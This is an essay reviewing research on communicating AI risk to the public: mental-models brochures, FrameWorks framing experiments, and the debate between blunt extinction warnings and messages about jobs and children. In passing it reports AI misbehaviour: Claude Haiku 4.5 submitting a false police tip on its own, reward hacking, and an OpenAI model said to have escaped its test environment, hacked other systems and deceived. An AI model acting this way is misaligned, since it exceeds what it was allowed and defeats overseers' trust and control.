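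The University of Exeter scoping review, *Evaluating the Mental Models Approach to Developing a Risk Communication*, summarizes the results. The first paper compared the group's new brochures with seven others, without testing them on readers. The new brochures were better structured but did not cover more of the relevant content, which is surprising because choosing the right content is the main point of the approach.

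For the second paper, the researchers randomly assigned undergraduates to read one of the new brochures, read the existing one or do an unrelated task. The students said what they were thinking as they read, recalled what they could, solved problems and took two tests. One test had 58 true-or-false statements on expert concepts and common misconceptions, and the other had seven multiple-choice questions about health effects, detection and repair. Readers of the new brochures knew more and commented more favorably on them.

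The problem-solving task is the most useful part of this design because it checks whether readers can apply what they have read to a householder's situation. However, the readers were undergraduates, few of whom are likely to own a house. The experiment shows that the approach can produce a clearer brochure than an official one, but it did not measure whether anyone then tested for radon.

### What the trials add up to

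In February 2014, the Exeter reviewers searched for published evaluations. They found more than 100 papers that used the mental models approach, but 90 stopped before producing a message. Only 12 studies tested a message. Eight of the 12 compared it with something besides a different version of itself or the readers' own earlier answers, and five assigned people to conditions at random.

| Topic | Compared with | Random assignment? | Result for the mental models message |
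|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power in space, 1993 | A brochure and another, unspecified control | No | More knowledge; no difference in attitude |
| Radon, 1994 (desk comparison) | Seven brochures | No readers | Better structure; no difference in coverage |
| Radon, 1994 (readers) | A brochure; an unrelated task | Yes | More knowledge; better comments |
| Magnetic fields from power lines, 1998 | No message | No | More knowledge |
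| Sexually transmitted disease, 2004 | A book; a brochure | Yes | No difference in knowledge; safer behavior; fewer infections |
| Workplace chemicals, 2004 | A leaflet and a brochure | No | Better comprehension |
| Mobile phone masts, 2011 | An unrelated text; a newspaper article | Yes | More knowledge; effects on perceptions and decisions |
| Contraceptive pill, 2012 | A brochure | Yes | No difference in knowledge, attitude or intention |

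The reviewers write that all 12 studies found a positive effect on at least some measures, but their own table shows that the contraceptive trial found no advantage on any of its three measures. Readers in that trial learned from both brochures. The trial was also one of the best designed, with random assignment, blinding and a follow-up after three months, and the rival brochure followed standard recommendations for evidence-based patient information. One trial is not conclusive, but it suggests that the approach may beat careless messages more easily than careful ones.

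The trial on sexually transmitted disease has the most impressive result. In interviews, Julie Downs and colleagues, including Bruine de Bruin and Fischhoff, had found that teenage girls felt they had little control over sexual decisions, and that some thought abstinence allowed anal sex. Their interactive video taught negotiation skills as well as facts. Six months later, girls in the control groups were twice as likely to be diagnosed with a sexually transmitted disease as those who used the video. The effect on reported sexual activity was significant for the first three months but not for the next three. Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom report that condom use increased, but the reviewers report no significant difference.

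It is hard to say how much of this success is due to the approach. The researchers wrote one of the control texts, the book, to contain the same information as the video, and the groups did not differ in what they knew afterward, so the benefit may have come from the video format or from practice in negotiation. The interviews did contribute something, because they revealed that the girls needed negotiation skills, which a list of medical facts would not have taught them.

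### Weak points and replies

The most basic weakness is the shortage of trials. Bostrom and colleagues, who invented the method, wrote in 1994 that "direct empirical evaluation is needed to assess its products". Twenty years later, the reviewers found only a dozen trials, seven of which had at least one of the inventors as an author. The reviewers saw no sign that those seven had better results than the rest, but with so few studies they could easily have missed a difference. They also left out unpublished work, and researchers are less likely to publish a trial that finds no effect.

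The defenders' best reply is that most communicators test nothing. Wong-Parodi and Bruine de Bruin explain that organizations often see no need for an evaluation, lack the skills to do one or won't pay for it. The reviewers add that many of the 90 unfinished studies ended with advice that other organizations may have used. They reasonably conclude only that the evidence is encouraging enough to justify a full systematic review.

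A related complaint is that the trials mostly measure knowledge, usually with tests that the message's own designers wrote. A test of facts found only in the new leaflet will favor its readers. When the girls in the control group received the same information in a book, the difference in knowledge disappeared. Knowledge and behavior also don't always change together, and they didn't in that trial. The reviewers answer that the right measure depends on the topic. Readers of a brochure about nuclear power in space can do little about it personally, so understanding or attitude may be the best outcome to measure. Most people are in a similar position with AI systems, though they can still vote, complain to a company or stop using a product, and researchers could ask about those actions in a trial.

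The objection that the full procedure takes too long is harder to answer. Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom reply that the work "need not be costly", because much evidence already exists about what people need to know on specific topics, and that the stakes justify the investment. This reply is convincing for radon or condoms, but less so for a new technology, where researchers have yet to collect that evidence. *The 'Mental Models' Methodology for Developing Communications* (Mayer and Bruine de Bruin, 2014) addresses four practical challenges of the method and adapts it for decisions about emerging technologies.

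How quickly a message goes out of date also depends on what it explains. A leaflet listing the websites and forms that AI agents have misused would need rewriting after every new incident report. A leaflet explaining why training agents to finish tasks can lead to this misuse would probably last longer, provided the experts are right about the cause.

Fischhoff's history of risk communication treats explanation as only one part of the task. It places the mental models approach in the third of eight stages, headed "All we have to do is explain what we mean by the numbers". Later stages include showing people that they are getting a good deal, treating them well and making them partners, and the last is "All of the above". Even perfectly coded interviews cannot make up for an organization that readers have good reason to distrust. Some critics go further and argue that lay beliefs that differ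 from the expert model are not errors at all.

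## The case for changing the public's general picture of AI

The FrameWorks Institute, a nonprofit think tank that studies how to present social issues to the public, doubts that correcting people's misconceptions about AI one at a time will help much. *Communicating About the Social Implications of AI* (Conklin, L'Hôte and colleagues, 2021) argues that a few shared assumptions make it hard for Americans to see how AI affects society. People also use these assumptions to interpret new facts.

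Suppose a campaigner says, correctly, that AI can harm poor people, meaning that a system trained on records of past discrimination tends to repeat it. Listeners who think of AI as a product will accept the claim but take it to mean that poor people can't afford good AI, or that they will be seen by a machine while rich people see a doctor. More facts about income won't help these listeners understand what the campaigner meant.

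### Cultural models and mental models

The FrameWorks Institute calls such an assumption a mindset, or cultural model, meaning a way of thinking that people across a society take for granted. Its *Mindset Shifts* (2020) distinguishes a mindset from a belief, which is something a person explicitly accepts as true. One example of a mindset is that natural forces outside anyone's control drive the economy. People who think this way may never have put it into words, but it will shape their opinions about wages, rents and taxes.

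People also hold several cultural models at once, even contradictory ones. FrameWorks Institute's *6 Things to Know about Cultural Mindsets* (2024) gives the example of a person who thinks in terms of "us vs. them" about party politics but of mutual dependence about the local school. A message's frame is the choice of definition, metaphor, example or value it uses to present its subject. According to FrameWorks, a frame can bring one cultural model to mind and leave another in the background.

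Like mental models interviews, FrameWorks interviews use open-ended questions and stop at saturation. But a mental models team starts from a decision and looks for beliefs that affect it, while FrameWorks starts from ideas that specialists and advocates want the public to understand. Its analysts then look for assumptions that interviewees rely on without stating them, and usually report only those found in a large majority of interviews. This suits a search for what a whole society takes for granted, but it would leave out a rare, dangerous belief that a mental models team would want to know about.

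The two methods also use different standards for beliefs. In the mental models approach, researchers check whether a belief is accurate and whether it matters for the decision. FrameWorks calls a mindset "productive" or "unproductive" according to whether it helps or blocks social change, so a true belief can be unproductive.

### Five obstacles

In August and September 2020, FrameWorks interviewed 11 researchers and advocates for an hour each. Four were generalists, and the others specialized in policing, child welfare or health care. In October it interviewed 25 members of the public for about two hours each, as the methods supplement to FrameWorks Institute's *Communicating about the Social Implications of AI* explains. The questions began with technology in general and moved on to AI in two of the three fields. Conklin and colleagues found five obstacles:

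1. People use "AI" for any impressive new device, such as a Fitbit, and overlook familiar uses, such as Google's search engine.
2. They don't know how predictive algorithms work. They imagine prediction as a kind of seeing, like a camera that catches a crime in progress or a fortune teller who foresees it.
3. They think of AI as a replacement for human beings, so they ask whether a robot could do a nurse's job but not how a nurse should use AI. One interviewee thought robots caring for children or the sick were as unrealistic as "a dress made of water".
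4. They put AI's mistakes down to glitches and its unequal effects down to price, and so miss how it can reproduce discrimination.
5. They see technology as objective and well meant, so they want regulation mainly to stop "bad actors" from abusing it.

The fourth and fifth obstacles would also mislead people about AI misbehavior. They lead to two of the mistaken explanations of the false tip to the Philadelphia police: that it was an ordinary bug, and that some user was to blame. Someone could give either explanation without missing any fact about the incident, which supports FrameWorks' view. But we can't tell from 25 interviews in 2020 how many people reason in either way now.

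### The frames FrameWorks tested

FrameWorks then looked for frames that would get around these obstacles, and published the results in *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026). Its researchers tried seven metaphors in 50 short interviews in December 2022. They compared five definitions of AI in an online pilot with 250 people, held six group sessions with six people each in August 2023, and finished with another 50 short interviews in August 2024.

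The main evidence comes from three survey experiments with 7,867 American adults. The researchers randomly assigned people to read one of 32 short messages, or no message, before answering questions. FrameWorks Institute's methods supplement dates all three experiments between July 2022 and March 2023. It also says that the group sessions of August 2023 helped to choose the messages, so at least one of these dates must be wrong.

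FrameWorks recommends defining AI as a computer process that finds patterns in large amounts of data, and adding that it isn't aware or conscious the way humans are. In the pilot, people rated nine statements about AI, read a definition and rated the statements again. Their answers improved on average, and 21 percent said their understanding had changed. But nobody rated the statements twice without reading a definition, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. FrameWorks also concedes that the definition alone didn't teach people that AI can be biased, and that saying AI is unlike humans might make it sound error-free.

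The second recommendation is to describe what people do at every stage. They choose and clean the data, design and test the program, and interpret the results. FrameWorks hopes readers will then see AI as something people can influence, which would help with the third obstacle.

The seven metaphors compared AI to an amplifier, steroids, a telescope, guessing the plot of a film, a credit score, a rigged game and a saw that cuts grooves in wood. In the experiments, the researchers tested the amplifier and a revised version of the rigged game, a "rigged system" run by the wealthy or by big corporations. They also tried some new metaphors, in which AI tears data into shreds and tapes them back together, mines data for something valuable, or echoes the biases of society.

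FrameWorks now recommends only "echo" and "amplify" as metaphors. People already use both words figuratively, and the two fit together, since an amplifier makes an echo louder and carries it further. FrameWorks warns that "echo" can backfire if readers think AI echoes the prejudices of individual programmers.

### How large the effects are

The supplement gives the following changes in agreement, compared with people who read nothing.

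| Message | Statement or idea | Change in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Echo | Biased generative AI causes harm | +1.75%, not significant |
| Echo, tied to social power | Biased generative AI causes harm | +6.50% |
| Amplify | AI is unbiased | −3.99% |
| Amplify | Biased AI causes harm | +3.57%, marginal |
| Two explanations of human involvement | AI doesn't need humans | −4.42% and −6.23%, one of them marginal |
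| Two versions of "garbage in, garbage out" | AI is unbiased | About −3% each |
| Two versions of "garbage in, garbage out" | Biased AI causes harm | +2.75% to +7.24%, not all significant |

These effects are small. FrameWorks converted answers from a seven-point scale to a 100-point scale, so one step on the original scale, such as from "neutral" to "somewhat agree", is about 17 points. Even if each percent is a full point on the 100-point scale, the largest effect is less than half a step.

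These effects are also uncertain. Roughly 225 people read each message. If answers typically varied by about 20 points from person to person, the difference between two groups of that size has a margin of error of almost 4 points, about as large as the effects of "amplify". FrameWorks asked five sets of questions in each experiment. With 32 messages, there were at least 160 comparisons, and about eight would be statistically significant by chance even if no message had any effect. The supplement mentions no correction for this.

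The test was also easy to pass, because people read in the "amplify" message that AI increases bias and then immediately answered whether AI is biased. They could agree more just because they remembered the message, and nobody checked what they thought a week later. The result for "echo" has another problem. The metaphor had little effect by itself and much more when the message also described a society in which the powerful have most of the control, so the added words about power may have caused the whole effect.

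FrameWorks also asked whether people supported particular policies, and whether they thought government, companies or society could reduce bias in AI. The second question measures something close to perceived efficacy. But the effects FrameWorks published to support its recommendations are all effects on understanding. Some interviewees suggested more regulation after reading the frames, but their answers don't show how many people would support it or whether they thought it would work.

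The experiments also don't test the institute's main claim, that a general picture matters more than particular facts. Researchers would have to compare a message that changes the picture with a leaflet that corrects specific mistakes, but FrameWorks compared its messages with no message. Several of the messages also consist largely of facts. A mental models team might have written much the same paragraph about human involvement after learning that people don't know who cleans the training data.

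FrameWorks' own theory is another reason to expect modest results. *Mindset Shifts* warns that changing a mindset takes decades, depends partly on events outside anyone's control, and works less well for complex or technical policy questions. Many questions about AI are technical, and AI systems change much faster than mindsets do.

### When reassurance becomes dismissal

Some participants in the interviews and group sessions said that AI thinks for itself and could one day "take over". After reading that AI isn't conscious, they seemed reassured and began to talk about it as a technology that people can control. FrameWorks counts this as a success but gives no effect size, because none of its published survey questions were about a takeover.

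Someone worried about misalignment would call this dismissal, because the participants treat a risk as unreal based on a fact that has little to do with it. A cleaning robot that learned the wrong goal in an office doesn't need to be conscious to throw away a child's toys. More capable systems could likewise do much greater damage while pursuing a goal nobody intended, whether or not they were conscious.

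FrameWorks can reasonably reply that if people fear AI because they imagine a conscious machine that wants to rule them, their fear rests on a doubtful premise, and communicators should say so. Such a fear can also be fatalistic. Some people interviewed in 2020 thought AI would almost inevitably replace human activities, and people who believe that have little reason to support a law. On this view, the definition returns people's attention to a problem they can do something about.

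But the correction removes a bad reason for worrying about losing control of AI without giving the better one, and readers may conclude that there is nothing left to worry about. Adding that a system doesn't need to be aware to do something its makers never intended might prevent this. Researchers could check by asking the two questions that detect fatalism before and after people read the message. If people only lowered their estimate of the risk, and explained that machines can't want anything, they would have learned from the message to dismiss the risk.

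### An answer key that goes out of date

FrameWorks measured misunderstanding in its surveys by counting agreement with statements it classed as misconceptions, such as "AI can think and reason just like humans can", "AI can develop a consciousness" and "AI does not need human input". A similar list about radon would stay accurate for decades, because the gas does not change. The AI list already has problems, and they differ from statement to statement.

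The statement about reasoning is ambiguous. Someone might disagree with it because AI systems work differently from brains, or agree because they solve problems that require reasoning. The reason for agreeing is much stronger now than when FrameWorks ran its tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report the length of task that AI models can complete about half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In March 2025, seven months after the last FrameWorks interviews, that length was about an hour. By November 2026 it was as much as 27 hours on a set of new, harder tasks.

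The statement about consciousness was a poor test item. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers on whether AI systems would be able to experience the world from their own point of view. The median researcher put the chance that some system already could at 1 percent, rising to 25 percent by 2034 and 70 percent by 2100. The public's medians were 5, 30 and 60 percent. AI researchers are not authorities on consciousness, but a survey shouldn't mark people wrong for thinking AI consciousness is possible when most of these researchers thought it likely by 2100. FrameWorks' recommended sentence, that AI isn't conscious as humans are, is easier to defend because it is about the present.

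Whether AI needs human input has become a matter of degree. People still decide what to build and which tasks to assign, but agents can now work for hours without instructions, and AI does a growing share of the work of developing new AI. Even specialists with access to a company's records find it hard to say how much difference this makes. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on confidential evidence, much of which had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic then removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders are even less able to judge whether an answer to the item is correct.

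An outdated answer key can reverse the meaning of a result. The explanations of human involvement moved people a few percent toward the answer FrameWorks considered correct. If the correct answer changes, the same explanations move people away from it by as much. FrameWorks also averages related statements into a single score and publishes only that score, so readers cannot remove a doubtful statement and recalculate. Researchers could avoid much of the problem by writing questions about a named kind of system at a stated date, asking specialists to recheck the answer key before each survey, and publishing the result for each statement.

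### A picture drawn for social bias

Conklin and colleagues say they narrowed their FrameWorks study to predictive algorithms, which estimate things such as where crime will occur or which children may need foster care. The MacArthur Foundation, their partner in the project, helped choose the specialists they interviewed. The resulting key ideas concern biased data, the values of designers, weak oversight and discrimination. FrameWorks also says its definition omits technical detail because it is meant as a starting point. Since FrameWorks did not set out to explain misalignment, it would be unfair to fault its messages for omitting reward hacking. But an ordinary reader will take a sentence that begins "AI is" as a general picture of AI, so it is fair to ask whether the messages can serve as one.

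The FrameWorks Institute's latest guidance, *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (August 2026), makes this question more pressing. In this toolkit for campaigners, the institute adds to its definition that AI uses the patterns it finds to make predictions or support decisions, and it extends its suggested examples to education, housing and employment. It also tells communicators never to describe AI as having intentions, motivations or agency of its own. It calls two storylines unproductive, techno-optimism and "techno-dystopia", in which an autonomous force threatens humanity, jobs and social life.

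The new definition is an improvement, but it still describes a system that advises a person who then acts, whereas Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted the police form itself. The emphasis on human involvement is also only partly right about that case. People at Anthropic are responsible for the choices behind the tip, but none of them checked it before it went out. Someone who has read that people behind every AI system make sure it works as designed would not expect that.

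The brief's picture can mislead even on its own subject. In its health care example, an insurer's algorithm treats patients who have spent little on care as high risk and so denies them treatment, which hurts Black families. In the best-documented case of this kind, the algorithm gave high scores to patients it predicted would be expensive, and high scores brought more care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied this software, which hospitals used to select patients for extra help, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. Because less money is spent on Black patients' care, they had to be sicker than white patients to get the same score. At the score that led to automatic enrollment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients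 receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

The software was biased because its developers had it predict cost when what mattered was illness. The bias would remain even if the spending records were perfectly accurate, so "garbage in, garbage out" explains this failure poorly. Training an agent to finish tasks is a similar mistake when its developers also want it to stop when it should. Both cases suggest a general picture that teaches people to ask what a system was built to score well on and how that differs from what its makers wanted. The toolkit comes close when it lists choosing goals among the decisions that people make about AI, but none of the 32 messages in the experiments explained how a badly chosen goal causes harm.

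## Warning plainly of extinction or starting from harms close to home

The FrameWorks Institute advises campaigners against stories in which an autonomous machine threatens humanity. Many people who work on AI risk think something like that could happen, and they disagree about whether to open with it. Some believe the public can handle being told the worst case directly, and that softening it misinforms people. Others believe people push talk of extinction away, and would start with harms to jobs and children.

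### The case for saying it outright

The best-known statement of the first view is the title of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where "it" means AI far more capable than any human. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he asks people, including those who work in AI policy, to say what they believe about the dangers "loudly and often". Listeners are good at reading social cues, so if a speaker seems ashamed of believing that AI will kill everyone, they will tend to treat the belief as shameful. If the speaker treats the danger as obvious, they are more likely to take it seriously. Soares also suspects that many people who tone the message down are uncomfortable contradicting the social consensus, and mistake that discomfort for evidence that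 the audience would react badly.

Another argument for warning plainly of extinction is honesty. Suppose a campaigner puts the chance of extinction at 30 percent but talks only about teenagers and chatbots. Listeners will get a wrong idea of what the campaigner believes, and they may support remedies, such as age limits, that do nothing about the larger danger. In terms of the mental models approach, the message omits the outcome that matters most to the decision. The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to inform the public about such risks, takes a similar position. Defenders of this position add that people have a right to know, and that few of those who heard about climate change in the 1990s now wish nobody had told them.

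Plain warnings have worked on at least one audience, British politicians. ControlAI, a campaign group, had no contacts in the British Parliament in December 2024. Sixteen months later, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (2026), its team of about three policy advisers had persuaded 125 politicians from different parties to sign a statement that recognizes the risk of extinction and calls for binding rules on the most powerful systems. The analysis isn't neutral, since it recommends further funding for ControlAI, but a count of signatures is hard to inflate. The count doesn't show how voters would react, because the politicians met the advisers as part of their job.

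In experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, reading about existential risk made participants more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about immediate harms (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*). Opponents of plain warnings sometimes object that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that are already happening, and these results are evidence against that.

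### The Observatory's media tests

The Observatory has also tested plain warnings on the public. *Paper Summary* (Otto, 2023) describes the first study, by Alexia Georgiadis. In December 2022 Georgiadis recruited 500 American and Dutch adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and divided them into ten groups of 50. Each group read one news article or watched one video about the danger. Before and after doing so, participants listed the three events they thought most likely to cause human extinction within a century, and estimated the chance that AI would cause it.

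The average estimate rose from 13.5 to 20.3 percent. Depending on the article or video, between 26 and 64 percent of participants added AI to their list or moved it up.

In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory repeated the test with 350 Americans and seven new items, and also asked them to rate their concern from 0 to 10. Average concern rose after every item, by 0.7 to 1.5 points. The average estimate of extinction risk rose most, by 11 percentage points, after an article by Yudkowsky in Time. An article by Barten and Yampolskiy, also in Time, raised it by only about 4 points, so trust in the outlet is unlikely to explain the gap. This mildly favors the blunt approach, but with 50 readers per article the difference could also be chance.

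The Observatory emphasizes trust in the outlet. About half the participants added AI to their list or moved it up after Yudkowsky's article or items from The Economist, CNBC and CNN, compared with about 30 percent after the two Fox News items. Fewer participants trusted Fox News. But in groups of 50, the difference between 48 and 30 percent has a margin of error of about 19 points. Prolific is also a poor place to compare these outlets. A reader commenting on *Paper Summary* warns that Prolific's users are quite liberal and educated, and that 74 percent of them voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump.

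The bigger problem is that neither study had a comparison group that read about something else. As in the FrameWorks experiments, people answered straight after reading, so they may have named AI only because the article was fresh in their minds. They may also have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The scoring of individual answers adds to the problem because it counts every rise as an effect and groups falls with no change. Someone who guesses 10 percent and later guesses 12, without any new thought, counts as a success. Averages avoid that flaw, but they would still include the effects of memory and politeness.

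A comparison group could have read about asteroids and answered the same questions. The Observatory could then have subtracted that group's change from the change in each of the other groups. The Observatory also measured only short-term effects.

### A book talk at Harvard

Soares tested the direct approach on March 11, 2026, at a public book event at Harvard. Kestin and Soares (2026) report surveys from before and after the event in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, then spent about 35 minutes answering questions and counterarguments from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and took questions from the audience. Of roughly 180 people present, 89 completed both surveys.

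In the main question, participants estimated the probability that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50 to 70 percent, which overstates the change because participants chose among seven ranges and the median moved up by one, from 40–60 percent to 60–80 percent. The mean rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Twenty-nine people moved up, six moved down and 54 gave the same answer twice.

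The people who moved up were mostly those who knew less about the subject. The table leaves out the one participant who had heard nothing about it before.

| Self-described familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

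The fall among experts comes from only two people, so it means little. The pattern in the other rows is clearer, and it has at least two explanations. Newcomers may have heard good arguments for the first time, while people who knew the arguments had already taken them into account. Or newcomers may have been less able to spot weaknesses in them. Respondents also reported their familiarity only after the event, and those who had just changed their minds may have been more willing to say they had known little beforehand.

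Self-selection limits whom these results apply to. People who attend a talk based on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are unlikely to be those who avoid the subject. The median attendee arrived with an estimate of 50 percent, compared with 5 percent for AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. Before Soares spoke, 93 percent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 percent of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The survey shows that a blunt case doesn't put off interested people, but it provides little evidence about the uninterested people the other camp is worried about.

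Without a control group, we can't tell whether the arguments moved people, even in this audience, or whether an hour among others who took the danger seriously would have done so by itself. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that attendees may have felt social pressure to report higher estimates, though the survey was anonymous. They could have had half of the people who signed up attend a talk on another subject instead, then given both groups the same survey. That would have helped to show what caused the change, but the result might not have applied to people who wouldn't sign up.

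### The case for starting with jobs and children

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues make the fullest case for the second view in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025). They work for the Seismic Foundation, which researches public attitudes to AI; Blue State, a campaign agency; and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They accept that AI could cause human extinction and want rules to prevent it. But they argue that governments rarely act against a strong industry lobby unless the public treats the issue as important, and that three years of prominent warnings have not produced a mass movement. They offer three psychological reasons.

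The first is that people avoid thinking about their own death. According to terror management theory, reminders of mortality make people defensive, so they cling to the views they already hold and minimize or reject the message. A title such as Yudkowsky and Soares's may catch the eye and then trigger this reaction. The second is exponential growth bias, which leads people to underestimate how fast something grows when it keeps doubling. Even highly educated people who know about the bias have it, so a forecast of AI rapidly improving itself feels unrealistic. The last is the self-reference effect, which means people tend to remember information better when they can connect it to themselves. Nobody has lived through an AI takeover, and people associate the idea with the killer robots and charismatic heroes they have seen in films.

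Trippenbach and colleagues concede that they have no direct experimental evidence for applying these theories to AI. The Observatory's results count somewhat against the first argument, because paid participants who hadn't come for a talk about extinction gave higher estimates after reading about it. A defender could reply that people dismiss the warning later, after they close the article, and the Observatory did not check for this. The second argument seems to support explaining better at least as much as changing the subject, because if people misjudge doubling, a communicator could show them what it does.

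Nuclear war is a difficult case for the third argument. Few people had experienced it, yet *The Day After*, a 1983 film about a nuclear attack, is one of the paper's own examples of media that moved the public. Trippenbach and colleagues answer that its audiences had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and that millions remembered cities burning in the Second World War. The reply is fair, but it suggests that AI warnings may become easier to believe as real incidents accumulate.

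### How the message test worked

Trippenbach and colleagues also had 1,063 Americans compare 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes, on October 20 and 21, 2025. Each person answered 15 questions. For each question, they saw four messages chosen at random and picked the most and least compelling, based on how likely the messages were to make them act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

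This method is called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. It forces people to choose, whereas on an ordinary rating scale many would give everything a high mark. A simple score for a message is

(times chosen as most compelling − times chosen as least compelling) ÷ times shown.

Each message appeared about 3,500 times in this test. If people chose a message as most compelling 1,050 times and as least compelling 700 times, its score would be 0.1. A score of zero means people chose the message as most compelling and least compelling equally often.

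| Theme | Average score |
|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest |
| Children | High, with the least variation |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest |
| Inequality | Negative |
| Mental health | Negative, but about zero without one unpopular message |
| Existential risk | Lowest |

*From catastrophic to concrete*, the Centre for Future Generations' summary of the paper, describes existential risk as the worst theme "across all demographics". But in the detailed results, existential risk came last or second to last in most groups, and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

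With so many comparisons, the low overall ranking is unlikely to be an accident of sampling. But MaxDiff scores are relative. Every question produces one winner and one loser, so the scores average about zero whether all 18 messages would get people to protest or none would. The test also recorded people's predictions of what would move them, which may be wrong. And an average can hide a committed minority. If 5 percent of people would devote their evenings to preventing extinction and everyone else found the message silly, it could start a movement despite a very low score.

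The winning theme, jobs, also has a problem, because people in focus groups cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw the threat as a political issue, and often thought it was their own responsibility to retrain.

A later British trial comes closer to measuring action. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), an essay by a technology entrepreneur, reports that Social Change Lab, which studies social movements, randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different AI harms. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, jobs 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. These scores are relative, so 14 does not mean that 14 percent would act. Extinction came last again, this time in a randomized comparison, but jobs did not come first. Over a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

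The essay's author finds the same pattern outside the laboratory. PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction risk, drew about 300 people to a London protest in February 2026, while a petition against one data center in Pennsylvania collected over 1,800 signatures. The comparison is unfair because signing a petition takes far less effort than marching, but the protests have still been small. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a Bay Area crowd that would have fit into a couple of train cars.

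The second view also assumes that public concern is low, but its supporters describe that concern inconsistently. In the Seismic Foundation's survey of five countries in June 2025, people ranked AI as a lesser problem than war, climate change and unemployment. Trippenbach and colleagues report that concern about losing control of AI was steady at around 60 percent, while the essay cites the same foundation for a fall from 67 to 36 percent in two years. Polls taken since September 2026 are relevant to whether concern is still as low as this camp assumes.

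### From a child's chatbot to superintelligence

Someone who starts with harms close to home can still talk about extinction later. The essay's title is an objection only to opening with it, and the essay predicts that a parent who learns why a companion chatbot can't be made reliably safe will start to wonder about other systems. It compares this with the response to the death of Molly Russell, a British girl whose father spoke out about harmful content on Instagram. Public anger that began with one child and one platform helped produce the Online Safety Act, which regulates platforms much more broadly.

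Trippenbach and colleagues hope for a similar spillover. Anger about chatbots and suicide could lead to safety testing before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers, all of which would also help against larger dangers. They admit that the response could instead stop at parental controls and content warnings. Campaigners would have to keep connecting the immediate harm to the general problem, and to do that they would need to explain the general problem, as the first camp wanted to do from the beginning.

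Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) offers some evidence on how to make that connection. In July and August 2026, Engagious ran two rounds of tests in which American conservatives and liberals turned a dial to show their reactions while listening to a script. Both rounds' scripts began with current problems such as jobs and harm to children before turning to catastrophe. The first round's script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. These warnings convinced liberals fairly well but did not convince conservatives.

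For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with a real incident involving Hugging Face, a company whose site hosts AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped from its restricted test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception. Most participants had not heard of it, many were horrified, and talk of catastrophe no longer seemed like scaremongering to them. Engagious had also changed other parts of the script, including by acknowledging that the subject sounds like Hollywood, so the incident may not fully explain the different reaction. But the result fits the second camp's view that people need a concrete example, and the first camp's view that they can then handle the larger warning.

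### Mobilizing, worrying and understanding

The two camps often miss each other's point because they want different results. The first mostly measures whether people's estimates of the danger go up. The second wants people to act, and judges messages by petition signatures and willingness to contact a politician. One result does not guarantee the other. Participants in the first Engagious round supported all six proposed policies, including a "kill switch" and mandatory incident reports, whether or not they worried about future catastrophe. Fear alone may also not be enough to make people act. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, a study of 1,200 Americans, found that showing people that regulation can work seemed to matter even more for their support than fear did.

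Neither camp mainly measures understanding. If someone reads a warning and concludes that chatbots will wake up and take revenge, the Observatory would count that as a success because their estimate of the risk has risen. It would count as a failure a reader who learns how reward hacking works, decides that developers can probably control it, and lowers their estimate from 30 percent to 10 percent, even though this reader now understands more. Similarly, a parent who signs a petition for age limits may have learned nothing about how AI systems go wrong.

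Newcomers at the Harvard event became considerably surer of their estimates, and people whose estimates changed also tended to become more confident. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people had updated their beliefs with greater clarity. They may be right, but people also become more confident when a poor argument persuades them, so measuring confidence can't replace testing understanding.

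In the second Engagious round, as catastrophe became more plausible to participants, they brought up *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Maximum Overdrive*, a film in which machines turn on people. They may have meant the films only as shorthand for losing control, or they may have thought the OpenAI model acted out of malice, like a film villain. If they thought it was malicious, they took the warning seriously for the wrong reason. An interviewer could have found out by asking why they thought the model behaved as it did.

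Campaigners who choose messages by the concern they raise could discard the most useful explanations. Noah Wilson gave 100 Americans, 20 of them friends and relatives, one of four short texts about catastrophic risk and asked how it had affected them. Overall, 79 percent said they were more concerned. A story about gradually losing control raised concern most, and an explanation of reward hacking, in which AI systems pursue goals too literally, raised it least. The differences between the texts were small enough to be chance. Wilson also had no comparison group that read something unrelated, and did not test what readers of the reward hacking text had learned.

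## The case that lay views are not errors

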